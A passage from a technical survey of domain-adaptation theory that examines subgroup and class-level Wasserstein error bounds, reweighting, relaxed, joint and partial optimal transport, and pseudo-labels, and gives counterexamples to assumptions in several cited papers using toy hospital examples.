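The first of the proof's two parts shows that the subgroup sum is at most MW1. Target subgroup l must receive mass w_T^l. If no source subgroup is closer to it than source subgroup l, every unit of that mass travels at least W1(P_S^l, P_T^l). Multiplying this distance by w_T^l and adding over all target subgroups gives the subgroup sum.

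The second part shows that MW1 is at most W1 + 4√ε. Liu and colleagues prove this by approximating both mixtures with finite sets of points, but a shorter argument gives the same constant. Collapsing each subgroup to its mean moves its mass by at most √ε on average, so doing this in both domains changes MW1 and W1 by at most 2√ε each. MW1 and W1 are equal for the collapsed domains, where every subgroup is a single point, so the original distances differ by at most 4√ε. This argument doesn't use the assumption that the subgroups are normally distributed, so the bound holds without it.

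Some extra term is necessary, though. Delon and Desolneux compare a normal distribution, treated as one subgroup, with an increasingly fine set of points that approximates it, each treated as its own subgroup. As the approximation improves, the ordinary Wasserstein distance, here computed from squared distances, falls to zero, while the restricted distance approaches √2 times the square root of the total variance, because the coupling has to match each point with the whole normal distribution.

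Liu and colleagues remark that in their experiments the inequality held even without 4√ε, but it can fail without that term. For example, two equally common source subgroups could be normally distributed around −0.1 and 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the two target subgroups around −0.5 and 0.5 with the same standard deviation. Each subgroup moves 0.4, so the subgroup sum is 0.40. The marginal distance is only about 0.09, because the subgroups overlap so much that most of their movements cancel.

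The extra term can also be large. The digit networks of Liu and colleagues use 128 features. If each feature had a standard deviation of 0.1 within a subgroup, the total variance would be 1.28 and 4√ε would be 4.5, even though the error cannot exceed 1. Their training method includes a loss that penalizes spread within each subgroup. Shrinking all the features would not help, because K would have to rise by the same factor.

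### The nearest-counterpart assumption

The first part of the proof requires that the nearest source subgroup to each target subgroup be its own counterpart. The 2023 preprint assumes the reverse, that the nearest target subgroup to each source subgroup is its own counterpart. The error occurs where the proof equates the target weight w_T^k with the total mass leaving source subgroup k, which is the source weight w_S^k.

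The direction matters, as a small example shows. Suppose the source has 99 percent of its mass at 0 and 1 percent at 10, and the target has half its mass at 0 and half at 4. The source point 10 then corresponds to the target point 4.

The preprint's assumption holds because the source point at 0 coincides with its counterpart, and the source point at 10 is 6 away from its counterpart and 10 away from the other target point. All the variances are zero, so the claimed inequality has no extra term. But the subgroup sum is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.0, which is larger than the marginal distance of 0.49 × 4 + 0.01 × 6 = 2.02. The marginal distance is smaller because the optimal transport plan takes almost all the mass for the target point at 4 from the source point at 0, which is nearer than its counterpart at 10. Replacing the points with very narrow normal distributions would barely change these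 numbers.

The theorem is true under the corrected assumption. The original assumption implies a similar result for the sum weighted by w_S^k, but the error bound requires the target weights.

Whether the corrected assumption is realistic depends on the representation. It fails when a target class is closer to a different source class than to its own, as both classes are in the swapped-label example, where the subgroup sum is 0.5 and the marginal distance is 0. An engineer who relies on the theorem therefore has to rule out the kind of mismatch that makes marginal alignment fail.

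### The reweighting assumption

The comparison of the complete bounds needs one more condition. Liu and colleagues assume that reweighting never raises the source error of any model in H:

Σ w_T^k ε_S^k(f) ≤ Σ w_S^k ε_S^k(f), for every f in H.

From this they conclude that the subgroup bound is at most 4√ε above the marginal bound. But for almost any useful class of models, the condition holds only if the subgroups have the same weights in the source and the target. Suppose there are two subgroups and the first is more common in the target than in the source. Then reweighting raises the error of every model that does worse on the first subgroup than on the second, which violates the condition. If the second subgroup is more common in the target instead, the models that do worse on it violate the condition. So a class that contains both kinds of model satisfies the condition only if the proportions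 do not change.

When the subgroups are the two classes, the models "always 0" and "always 1" are enough to force the weights to be equal. In the example with shares of 70/30 and 30/70, "always 0" has a source error of 30 percent and a reweighted error of 70 percent. With more subgroups, the weights must be equal if, for each subgroup, H contains a model that is wrong on that subgroup and right everywhere else. In the preprint's theorem, H is the set of all functions with values between 0 and 1, which contains such models whenever the subgroups do not overlap.

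When the weights are equal, the two bounds have the same source-error term. By the gluing argument, the distance term of the subgroup bound is at least as large as that of the marginal bound, so only the joint-error term can be smaller. Because the theorem assumes equal weights, it does not cover the changes in class proportions that motivated it.

Liu and colleagues argue that the assumption is likely to hold because their algorithm minimises its left-hand side. Lowering that side for the trained model does not guarantee that it falls below the right-hand side, as the model with errors of 1 and 20 percent shows. The proof needs the assumption to hold only for f and the best joint model h*, which is much weaker than requiring it for all of H. An engineer who knows the target weights can check it for f, but checking it for h* requires target labels, because h* cannot be identified without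 them. When the subgroups are classes and H contains the constant models, the check on h* is unnecessary because every λ_k* is zero.

The abstract of the journal version, *Understanding and Robustifying Sub-Domain Alignment for Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), still describes the subgroup bound, without conditions, as "at least as strong" as bounds without subgroups. This is not always true. If the two overlapping pairs of normal distributions above all have label 0, both bounds have the same source error and no joint error, but the distance term is 0.40 in the subgroup bound and 0.09 in the marginal bound. The abstract also warns that subgroup methods may perform worse when the subgroup weights shift, so the journal version adds a correction for such shifts.

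### How fine the subgroups should be

Splitting a class further can tighten the bound for the same reason as splitting a domain: the proportions inside the class have changed. The earlier example of a target inside the source shows how much this can matter. The source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 1 above 0.5, and the target covers only 0.9 to 1. Every score in the table has a target error of 0.

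| Score rises between | K | Marginal bound | Class-level bound | Class 1 also split at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.525 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 5 | 4.6 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 50 | 45.01 | 10.005 | 0 |

The class-level bound excludes the source examples with label 0, since the target has none. Class 1 has a source error of 0.05, and its mean moves from 0.75 to 0.95, so with K = 5 the bound is 0.05 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.05. This is far below 4.6 but remains vacuous, because K still comes from the steep part of the score.

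Splitting class 1 at 0.9 removes the problem. The lower piece holds 80 percent of the class in the source and none of it in the target, so it gets a weight of zero. The upper piece has the same distribution in both domains, and every score in the table is correct on that piece.

A finer split can also make the bound worse. Suppose half of the pneumonia patients at each hospital are under 60. At the first hospital, the younger patients' features are at 0 and the older patients' are at 1, and at the second hospital these positions are swapped. The class as a whole has the same feature distribution at both hospitals, so its distance is zero. But each age group moves a distance of 1, so splitting by age increases the bound by K times the share of target patients who have pneumonia. The model's error on the class is the same at both hospitals, because f depends only on the features. Splitting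 by class already removes λ*, so a finer split with unchanged proportions cannot tighten the bound.

The number of examples also limits the benefit of splitting the bound. If ten equally common subgroups all spread over the same five-dimensional region, each has a tenth of the examples. Sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/5) with n examples, so the error in each distance is about 1.6 times as large as for the undivided domain. If the subgroups are instead ten compact cells of that region, their smaller width roughly cancels this increase. Sampling error in rare subgroups adds less to the bound than their small samples suggest, because the bound multiplies each distance by the subgroup's target weight.

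The subgroups so far have had fixed counterparts, but clusters found in unlabelled data do not. *Theoretical Guarantees for Domain Adaptation with Hierarchical Optimal Transport* (2022) uses the optimal transport plan to match source classes with target clusters, with a distance of the same form as MW1. By the gluing argument, this distance is never smaller than the marginal W1. The paper acknowledges that its bound may therefore seem less tight than the one by Redko and colleagues, but defends it because it explicitly reflects an algorithm designed to keep classes compact during transport. That is a reason to train with the bound, but it does not make the bound tighter. In the swapped-label example, the optimal plan would also match the wrong classes and give a distance of zero.

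### Several source domains

A hospital may have labelled images from several other hospitals and need to decide how much to rely on each. Marginal distances can be misleading, because two sources may look equally close to the target when only one labels its images the same way as the target. Shui and colleagues therefore take a weighted average of the class-level bound over the sources. Their rule for choosing the weights favours sources with low reweighted error and small class distances, but discourages putting all the weight on one source, since that would leave fewer examples to learn from.

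Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, consider a harder problem in which no target data are available during training, not even unlabelled ones. They hold out one labelled source domain as a stand-in for the target and compare it with the mixture of the others. Writing S for that mixture and T for the domain held out, their bound is

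ε_T(f) ≤ ε_S(f) + Σ |w_T^k − w_S^k| ε_S^k(f) + L Σ w_T^k W1(P_S^k, P_T^k),

where k runs over the classes and L limits how fast the loss changes with the features. Since all of these domains have labels, researchers can estimate every term, although this gives no guarantee for a hospital whose data they have never seen.

The formula separates the effects of changed class proportions and changed features, but it is looser than the class-level bound. Because it uses absolute values, every change in a class's share adds to the bound, even when a class the model often gets wrong becomes rarer. For the toy hospital under label shift, the bound is 8 + 10 = 18 percent, compared with the exact 14 percent from reweighting.

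Comparing the target with a mixture of sources can give a smaller distance than comparing it with each source separately. Suppose all pneumonia features are at −1 in one source and at 1 in another, while the target has half of them at each position. The distance from each source to the target is 1, so the averaged distance of Shui and colleagues is also 1. An equal mixture of the two sources matches the target exactly, so its distance to the target is 0.

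Yeom and colleagues also try to connect the class distances to a loss that a network can minimise. This loss pulls each example towards the average features of its class in the other domains. Their theorem bounds the weighted sum of class distances by the loss, plus a measure of how widely the source features scatter, plus R, the diameter of the feature space. Because no W1 distance can exceed R, and the loss and the scatter are never negative, the inequality holds whatever their values are. Minimising the loss cannot bring the bound below R. The method has state-of-the-art accuracy on the benchmarks Yeom and colleagues report, but this theorem does not explain why.

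Their final bound applies to any unseen target. It is the average source error plus L times the W1 distance between the target and a mixture of the sources. The bound is valid only if the distance compares labels as well as features. If it compared only features, the swapped-label example would be a counterexample, because the source error and the distance are both 0 while the target error is 1.

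## Reweighted, relaxed, joint and partial transport

A hospital needs target labels to compute the class-level bound, because the bound depends on the target's class shares and on how far each class has moved. Other bounds start from the marginal version and change one part of it, by reweighting the source, relaxing the alignment requirement, comparing fewer models, transporting predicted labels together with the features, or leaving part of the mass in place. Each change lowers a measurable term but requires an assumption about the target labels.

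### Generalized label shift

Ordinary label shift requires pneumonia to look the same on X-rays from both hospitals, which fails as soon as the scanners differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* moves the requirement from the images to the features. A representation Z satisfies generalized label shift if

P_S(Z | Y = k) = P_T(Z | Y = k), for every class k.

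The class shares may still differ. If every image has a definite label, a representation consisting only of that label satisfies the condition, so the condition is compatible with perfect prediction. A representation that maps every image to the same point also satisfies it, so the condition is useful only together with a low source error.

The paper bounds the change in error without using a distance between the pooled features. Let B be the model's highest error rate on any source class. Let Δ be the largest difference, between the two domains, in how often the model mistakes one particular class for another. With c classes,

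|ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)| ≤ B · Σ |w_T^k − w_S^k| + 2(c − 1)Δ.

Under generalized label shift, Δ is zero because the model's predictions depend only on Z. For the toy hospital under label shift, the class shares change by 0.8 in total and B is 20 percent, so the target error is at most 8 + 16 = 24 percent. The true error is 14 percent. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound of 20 percent here, because if no class's error rate changes, the target error cannot exceed B.

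Under covariate shift, Δ is 14 points and the bound rises to 45 percent, compared with a class-level bound of 24.5 percent and a true error of 12.5 percent. With 65 classes, the factor multiplying Δ would be 128. The assumption is more useful for estimating the target's class shares than for this inequality.

### Estimating class weights from a confusion matrix

Let ω_k = w_T^k / w_S^k be the importance weight of class k. The confusion matrix M records the model's source predictions: M_jk is the share of source examples that belong to class k and that the model assigns to class j. If μ_j is the share of target examples that the model assigns to class j, then generalized label shift implies

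μ_j = Σ M_jk ω_k, summed over the classes k.

The hospital knows M and μ, so it can solve for the weights. In the toy example, the equations are 0.16ω₁ + 0.04ω₀ = 0.5 and 0.04ω₁ + 0.76ω₀ = 0.5. The solution is ω₁ = 3 and ω₀ = 0.5, the same weights the hospital found earlier by assuming label shift.

A weak classifier makes the solution unstable. If the model flagged 55 percent of patients with pneumonia and 45 percent of those without it, a one-point error in μ would change the estimated share of pneumonia cases by ten points. The paper therefore replaces inverting M with a search for the nonnegative weights that fit the equations most closely while making the class shares add up to 1.

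As with ordinary label shift, a good fit does not prove that the assumption holds. Under covariate shift, the method would again estimate that 60 percent of patients have pneumonia, although the true share is 42.5 percent.

During training, the weights and the representation also depend on each other, because after each pass through the data the algorithm estimates the weights from the model's current predictions and then aligns the target with the reweighted source. This loop can settle on wrong weights. Suppose 70 percent of source examples and 30 percent of target examples have label 1, and the representation puts target examples with label 0 exactly where source examples with label 1 lie, and target examples with label 1 where source examples with label 0 lie. The features then match without any reweighting. A model with no source errors assigns label 1 to 70 percent of the target, so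 both estimated weights equal 1 and nothing changes further, even though the model is wrong on every target example.

The paper proves that aligning the target with the correctly reweighted source produces generalized label shift if the feature space divides into one region per class, each containing all examples of that class from both domains. This condition rules out the swap, but checking it requires target labels.

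Reweighting helped in experiments on VisDA, which consists of synthetic and real images of objects, and Office-Home, which consists of images of everyday objects in four visual styles. The researchers removed 70 percent of the examples from half of the source classes and trained DANN with and without weights.

| Target accuracy | Source training only | DANN | DANN, estimated weights | DANN, true weights |
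|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

On the digits, nearly all of the gain came from reweighting the alignment. Reweighting only the classification loss raised accuracy by about one point. Each figure is the best test accuracy at any stage of training, which no one could identify without target labels.

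### When the classes have moved as well

Generalized label shift fails if the features of a class differ between the domains. Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, prove a bound that includes both kinds of mismatch:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2K · W1(S, T) + (1 + R) · ε_S(h_S) + E_T|f_S − f_T|.

Here h_S is the best model on the source, and f_S and f_T are the average labels at each feature in the source and target domains. R is the maximum, over all classes and features, of the class's importance weight times the ratio of its target density to its source density. R is at least 1, and equals 1 if neither the class shares nor the distribution of features within each class has changed.

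For the toy hospital under label shift, R is 3 and the bound is 8 + 60 + 32 + 17.5 = 117.5 percent. Reweighting the source to the target's class shares makes the two domains identical, so the bound falls to 14 + 0 + 28 + 0 = 42 percent. This is three times the true error of 14 percent, because the first term counts that error once and the third counts it twice.

R shows the two sources of mismatch, but it does not tighten the bound. The proof uses R only to bound the target error of h_S by its source error, and the ratio of the pooled feature densities is enough for that. This ratio never exceeds R and does not depend on labels.

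To estimate the target's class shares, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues divide the target into clusters and match these with the source classes to minimize the total distance. This can work even when estimates from the confusion matrix are wrong. Suppose source classes A and B lie at 0 and 1, and both shift right by one unit in the target, to 1 and 2. A classifier with a threshold at 0.5 assigns every target example to B, so the confusion matrix gives A a share of zero. Clustering finds two groups, and matching by squared distance pairs them correctly, because the correct pairing totals 1 + 1 = 2 and the swapped pairing totals 4 + 0 = 4.

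The method assumes that the correct pairing of source and target classes has the smallest total transport distance, which Rakotomamonjy and colleagues say they cannot check after training. They also conclude that, under this assumption, every class matches if the W1 between the reweighted source and the target is zero. Their proof covers a distance between collections of classes, and the conclusion does not hold for the pooled features. For example, suppose two equally common classes have all their examples at position 0 or 1. In the source, 60 percent of the first class and 40 percent of the second are at 0. In the target, these shares are 90 and 10 percent. The correct pairing still has the smallest total distance, and the pooled features are split evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, so their W1 is zero. But the W1 between each class's source and target distributions is 0.3.

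Their estimates of the class shares were better than those from the confusion matrix in 12 of 16 comparisons. The confusion matrix did better on some tasks, such as MNIST to USPS with strongly unequal classes, where it led to a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 94.1 percent, against 89.7 percent for clustering.

Goyal and Edwards (2025), in *Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift*, choose the class weights that minimise W1 between the reweighted source and the target, without using a classifier. This is a linear program, and it can give some source classes zero weight. Their bound also contains the difference between P(y | z) in the two domains. Reweighting classes can change this difference, as it does in the toy hospital under label shift, but they assume it does not and so leave the difference out of the minimisation.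 Their method is meant for targets whose classes may not occur in the source, so it also needs a few labelled target examples.

### Asking less of the alignment

Perfect alignment forces errors when class shares differ. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, require only that

p_T(z) ≤ (1 + β) · p_S(z), for every feature z,

where p_S and p_T are the feature densities. With β = 0 this is exact alignment. With a larger β, the target may concentrate on one part of the source, as long as it stays within it.

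If a feature has the same meaning in both domains, this condition alone gives ε_T(h) ≤ (1 + β) · ε_S(h), since no region where h makes errors can be more than 1 + β times as common in the target. In the earlier example with source inputs between 0 and 1 and target inputs between 0.9 and 1, the density ratio is 10. The score with K = 5 has a source error of 0.05, so the bound is 0.5, compared with 4.6 for the marginal Wasserstein bound. The true target error is 0, but the factor of 10 is necessary because the target error can be 10 times the source error if the labels change at 0.9 instead of 0.5.

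Class shares determine how large β must be. Suppose label 1 makes up 70 percent of the source and 30 percent of the target, and a model makes no errors on either domain. The region where it predicts 0 then contains 30 percent of the source and 70 percent of the target. The density ratio must reach at least 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 somewhere in that region, so β is at least 1.33. That value is enough if the features within each class match across the two domains.

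The minimum β depends on the direction of transfer. It is 0.5 from Mount Sinai to the NIH, where pneumonia is much rarer, and 27.5 from the NIH to Mount Sinai. In the second case, the bound multiplies the source error by 28.5.

A bounded density ratio does not prevent the representation from matching the wrong classes. Wu and colleagues therefore add a condition on the inputs. Suppose the representation has Lipschitz constant L and keeps the two source classes at least a distance m apart. Two inputs closer than m/L then have features closer than m, so a chain of such inputs cannot jump from one class's region to the other's. If a chain of inputs with the same label links a target example to the source, the representation must put that example on the correct side. The full bound is

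ε_T(h) ≤ (1 + β) · ε_S(h) + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃,

where δ₁ is the share of the target that violates the density condition, δ₂ is the share of the source outside the two separated regions, and δ₃ is the share of the target without a suitable chain. The hospital cannot estimate δ₃ without target labels. Wu and colleagues give the example of a source with small and medium-sized cats and dogs and a target with medium-sized and large ones, where the medium-sized animals provide the link. In the swapped-label example the domains lie far apart, so no chains exist, δ₃ is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

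In a synthetic test, label 1 made up 50 percent of the source and 90 percent of the target, so under the theory β had to be at least 0.8. DANN reached 59 percent accuracy, below the 89 percent from training on the source alone. All five relaxed methods exceeded 99 percent with β = 4. Two of them also exceeded 97 percent with β = 0.5, which the theory does not explain.

Relaxation can reduce accuracy when the class shares have not changed. When adapting from USPS to MNIST with all ten digits, DANN reached 81.9 percent accuracy, while the relaxed versions reached between 58.5 and 78.8 percent. The best β is also hard to predict. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues tested a relaxed Wasserstein distance on VisDA. In one setting, balanced accuracy was 93.2 percent with β = 2 and 60.7 percent with β = 4. In another, it was 77.1 percent with β = 2 and 94.4 percent with β = 4.

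### Comparing only models with low source error

The Ben-David proof replaces the pair h and h* with the worst pair of models in the class. But training usually gives h a low source error, and the source error of h* is at most λ*. A localized divergence therefore compares only models whose source error is at most a limit r.

If r is 8 percent in the toy hospital under covariate shift, only one of the four possible rules, "shadow means pneumonia", meets the limit. With one model left, no two models can disagree, so the divergence falls from 30 percent to zero and the bound from 58.5 to 28.5 percent. If r is too small, however, the restricted class may exclude the model that does well on both domains. The bound must then use the best joint error among the remaining models, λ*_r, which can be much higher than λ*.

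Dhouib and Maghsudi (2022), in *Connecting Sufficient Conditions for Domain Adaptation*, show that localization is closely related to the β-relaxation. Let g(x) be the disagreement between two models whose source errors are at most r. By the triangle inequality, its source average is at most 2r, so

E_T[g] − E_S[g] = (E_T[g] − (1 + β)E_S[g]) + β · E_S[g] ≤ D_β + 2βr,

where D_β is the largest value of the bracket over all pairs of models. If the target density is at most 1 + β times the source density, D_β is zero. An engineer can thus remove the distance by accepting a larger β, at a cost proportional to the source error.

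They also add a separate mass β_k to each class k, instead of multiplying the whole source by 1 + β. If only the class shares have changed, the total mass they need to add is the sum of the increases in class share, which is never more than 1. For the change from 70/30 to 30/70, that total is 0.4, compared with a β of 1.33. From the NIH to Mount Sinai, it is 0.33, compared with a β of 27.5.

Comparing 0.4 with 1.33 overstates the gain, because 0.4 multiplies the error on one class and 1.33 multiplies the average error. If a model with source error ε makes all its errors on the class whose share is 30 percent, its error on that class is ε/0.3, and 0.4 × ε/0.3 is again 1.33ε. The class-level version is tighter to the extent that the model's error on the growing class is below this worst case.

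### A faster rate from f-divergences

An f-divergence measures how far the ratio of two densities is from 1. The best-known example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Wang and Mao, in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, define a version that depends on the model class. For KL, it is

D(h) = sup (E_T[t · ℓ(h, h′)] − log E_S[exp(t · ℓ(h, h′))]),

where ℓ is a loss between 0 and 1 and the supremum runs over all models h′ and numbers t. D(h) never exceeds the KL divergence between the two domains. The resulting bound is

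ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + √(2D(h)) + λ*.

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded losses, would give √(D(h)/2), which is half of √(2D(h)). The square root makes the bound loose when D is small. For example, if D is 0.01, √(2D) is 0.14.

Localization removes the square root. If h and h′ have source errors of at most r₁ and r, Wang and Mao prove that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D_r(h)/C₁ + C₂ · (r + r₁) + λ*_r,

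where D_r uses only the models h′ within the limit, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that must satisfy a condition depending on r + r₁. As r + r₁ approaches zero, the distance term approaches 0.79 · D_r, or 0.008 if D_r is 0.01.

With n examples, a divergence that shrinks as 1/n now contributes an error of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, so four times as many examples cut this term to a quarter instead of a half. The bound also contains a sampling term of order √((r + r₁)/n), so the whole bound reaches the faster rate only if the source errors also shrink roughly as 1/n. If r + r₁ stays at 0.01, the sampling term is a tenth of its usual size but still shrinks as 1/√n. If the two hospitals differ, D_r may stay well above zero however many images they collect.

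On Office-Home, the best version of Wang and Mao's method reached an average accuracy of 70.2 percent, compared with 68.5 percent for an earlier method based on f-divergences and 57.6 percent for DANN. The training objective doesn't enforce a limit r on the source error, so they rely on ordinary training to keep that error low.

### Transporting features and labels together

Joint distribution optimal transport, or JDOT, includes labels in the cost of moving mass. Courty, Flamary and colleagues introduced it in 2017. Since target labels are missing, the method uses the model's own predictions in their place. Moving a source example (x, y) to a target input x′ costs

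α · d(x, x′) + L(y, h(x′)),

where L is the loss and α sets the weight of the features. Let J(h) be the average cost of the cheapest coupling. Training changes h to lower J(h), so the model learns to give each target input the label of the source examples that move there.

The bound needs a reference model h* that does well on both domains and rarely changes much between coupled points. For a slope s, let φ(s) be the probability, under the cheapest coupling, that

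|h*(x) − h*(x′)| > s · d(x, x′).

An ordinary Lipschitz condition would require φ(s) = 0. The probabilistic version allows exceptions, such as pairs on opposite sides of a sharp class boundary. For scores between 0 and 1, absolute error and α = s, the proof has three steps:

1. By the triangle inequality, ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + E_T|h − h*|.
2. For a coupled pair, |h(x′) − h*(x′)| ≤ |h(x′) − y| + |y − h*(x)| + |h*(x) − h*(x′)|.
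3. The last difference is at most s · d(x, x′), except with probability φ(s), when it is at most 1. Averaging over the coupling gives

ε_T(h) ≤ J(h) + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) + φ(s).

With finite samples, the bound also includes a sampling term. The source error of h does not appear separately, because J(h) already compares the model's predictions with source labels.

In the swapped-label example, the predicted labels cannot distinguish the correct rule from its exact reverse. Every target input lies to the right of every source input, so every coupling moves the mass an average distance of 2. Both rules predict label 1 for half of the target, so both can match all source labels. With s = 0.1, J(h) is 0.2 for both rules. The bounds differ only because φ(s) is 0 for the correct rule and 1 for the reverse. They are 0.2 and 1.2, while the true errors are 0 and 1. The hospital would have to know h*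 to compute φ(s).

On the shifted features, a threshold at ½ has J(h) = 0 and φ(s) = 0, but its target error is 1. The joint error of h* then accounts for the whole bound. JDOT can therefore correct a poor match only if the geometry of the features favours the correct match. Errors in the predicted labels also enter J(h) directly.

### Transporting groups first

*Theoretical Guarantees for Domain Adaptation with Hierarchical Optimal Transport* uses a hierarchical distance that matches source classes with target clusters. If the group weights reproduce the two domains, this distance is never smaller than the marginal W1, so with the same λ* its bound is never tighter than the marginal W1 bound.

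Giving all groups the same weight, as the finite-sample theorem does, doesn't avoid this problem, because it can make the distance too small for a valid bound. In the earlier example with clusters near −1.5 and 1.5, the shares change from 70/30 to 30/70. Equal weights give a hierarchical distance of 0.10, while the marginal distance is 1.30. A model that always predicts 0 has a source error of 0.30, and λ* is at most 0.01, so before adding the sampling term the bound is at most 0.41, which is below the model's target error of 0.70.

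The sampling term shrinks as the number of groups grows, so collecting more X-rays from the same groups does not reduce it. The theorem also requires a number larger than the dimension of the space of probability distributions. That dimension is infinite unless the groups come from a restricted family, such as normal distributions.

A corollary states explicitly which groups to align. Its bound includes the sum of the distances between matched groups and c(c − 1) times the largest distance between unmatched groups, where c is the number of groups. With ten groups that factor is 90, so this bound is much looser than the original.

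### Leaving part of the source behind

If the first hospital labels 65 diseases and the second treats only 25 of them, full transport must still move the other 40 classes onto target data. *Theoretical Performance Guarantees for Partial Domain Adaptation via Partial Optimal Transport* (Naram, Hellström and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance that leaves those classes out of the transport.

The partial Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of moving a total mass a from the source to the target. Each source point may send up to 1/b times its own mass, and each target point may receive at most its own. When a = 1, every target point receives its full mass, and the distance equals the relaxed Wasserstein distance of Wu and colleagues with 1 + β = 1/b. When a is below 1, some target outliers can also stay unmatched.

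For example, suppose half of the source examples are at 0 and the other half, from a class absent from the target, are at 10. All target examples are at 1. The ordinary W1 distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, all the mass moved to the target can come from the points at 0, so the partial distance is 1.

The source weights follow from the proof. For a = 1, let Π_ij be the mass that source example i sends to target example j, and let p_i be the total that example i sends. For any coupled pair, going through a reference classifier gives

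target loss at j ≤ source loss at i + 2K · distance + the reference classifier's losses at i and j.

Multiplying by Π_ij and adding over all pairs turns the left side into the average loss on the target sample. On the right, each source loss now has the weight p_i, so

target sample loss ≤ Σ p_i · (source loss at i) + 2K · (partial distance) + 2Λ.

Here Λ is the reference classifier's largest loss on any source or target example. When a < 1, the bound divides the first two terms by a and adds a penalty for target examples that receive too little mass.

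Because Λ is a maximum, a single pair of patients can make the stated bound vacuous. If two patients have the same features but only one has pneumonia, every score is off by at least 0.5 for one of them, so 2Λ is at least 1. The proof can instead average the reference classifier's losses over the coupled pairs, which gives its weighted source error plus its weighted target error. This sum is never more than 2Λ and can be far smaller. Both versions of the bound require target labels.

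The distance between the samples appears directly because the proof never uses the true distributions. Naram and colleagues then apply a PAC-Bayes theorem to get from the target sample to new target examples. The theorem applies to a model drawn at random from a distribution that training selects, and it adds a term that depends on the KL divergence between that distribution and one fixed before training. At the best setting of a parameter, which the researcher must also fix in advance, the term is √((KL + log(1/δ))/(2n)) for n target examples. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of 1,000, it is 0.22. This approach avoids a separate correction for W1, but the distance between the samples can still be too large in high dimensions.

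Partial transport selects source mass by its distance from the target, not by its class. If source class A is at 0, an unrelated source class is at 3 and the target examples of class A are at 2, mass moves from the unrelated class because it is closer, and the weights concentrate on the wrong labels.

Naram and colleagues tested the weights on Office-Home, with all 65 classes in the source and 25 in the target. On one of the twelve tasks, 58 percent of source images came from classes absent from the target, and the method gave these images 6 percent of the total weight. Accuracy averaged over all tasks was 77.6 percent with these weights and 76.0 percent with equal weights. An existing heuristic, which weights each source class by how often the model predicts it on the target, also reached 77.6 percent.

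The best existing method, ARPM, reached 81.7 percent accuracy with its own weights and 82.0 percent with the new ones, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Training also used cross-entropy, which does not satisfy the triangle inequality that the theorem assumes, so these results support the weighting scheme more than the bound.

The table lists, for each variant, the distance it uses, the assumption it adds and the term that requires target labels.

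| Variant | Distance | Extra assumption | Term that cannot be estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized label shift | Change in class shares, times the highest class error | Each class has the same features in both domains | Δ, the change in how often the model confuses two classes |
| Reweighting with clusters | W1 from the reweighted source to the target | The correct pairing of clusters and classes is the cheapest | R and the difference between f_S and f_T |
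| β-relaxation | Excess of the target density over 1 + β times the source density | Chains of inputs with the same label link the target to the source | δ₃, the share of the target without such a chain |
| Localized f-divergence | Divergence over models with source error at most r | One of these models also does well on the target | λ*_r |
| Joint transport (JDOT) | W1 over features and predicted labels | The reference model rarely changes sharply between coupled points | φ(s) and the joint error of h* |
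| Hierarchical transport | W1 between groups | Group weights reproduce both domains | λ* |
| Partial transport | Lowest cost of moving mass a | One classifier has a low loss on every source and target example | Λ |

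## Estimating subgroup distances without target labels

To compute the class-level bound, the second hospital must know which of its patients have pneumonia, but it doesn't have those labels. Most algorithms instead use pseudo-labels, which the current model assigns to the target examples and training treats as true. *Deep Subdomain Adaptation Network for Image Classification* (2021), for example, uses the network's own outputs this way. This is circular, because the pseudo-labels are only as accurate as the model whose error the bound is supposed to limit.

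### Zero distances between the wrong classes

In the swapped-label example, the shifted features with label 1 fill the upper half of the interval from 0 to 1 in the source and the lower half in the target. A classifier trained on the source gives every target feature above ½ the pseudo-label 1, so each pseudo-class has the same distribution as the source class with that label, and both class distances are zero. For the score f(x) = x, the estimated bound therefore equals the source error of 0.25, but the target error is 0.75.

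The theorem itself still holds. It is true for any labelling of the target, including a false one, so the estimate is a valid bound on the average gap between the score and the pseudo-labels, which is indeed 0.25. If a share η of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the triangle inequality gives

ε_T(f) ≤ (estimated bound) + η.

Here η is 1 and the right side is 1.25. When the pseudo-labels come from the model itself, η is the error rate the hospital wanted to bound.

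Splitting by pseudo-class brings back the joint-error term that splitting by true class removed. The two pseudo-classes here are the lower and upper halves of the interval, and λ_k* equals 1 for both.

In the toy hospital, every image with a shadow has the pseudo-label "pneumonia". The three targets contain the same images, so they all get the same estimate.

| Target | True error | Bound with true labels | Estimate with pseudo-labels |
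|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 12.5% | 24.5% | 25% |
| Label shift | 14% | 14% | 25% |
| Conditional shift | 32.5% | 36.5% | 25% |

Half of the 25 points come from the reweighted source error. The other half come from class distances, which arise because every pseudo-labelled pneumonia image has a shadow, but only 80 percent of the real pneumonia images in the source do. The estimate is too high under label shift and falls below the true error under conditional shift.

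Putting the estimated labels into the transport cost, as JDOT does, doesn't avoid the problem. A second partial-transport bound by Naram and colleagues, which builds on the same idea, doesn't avoid it either.

### DARSA step by step

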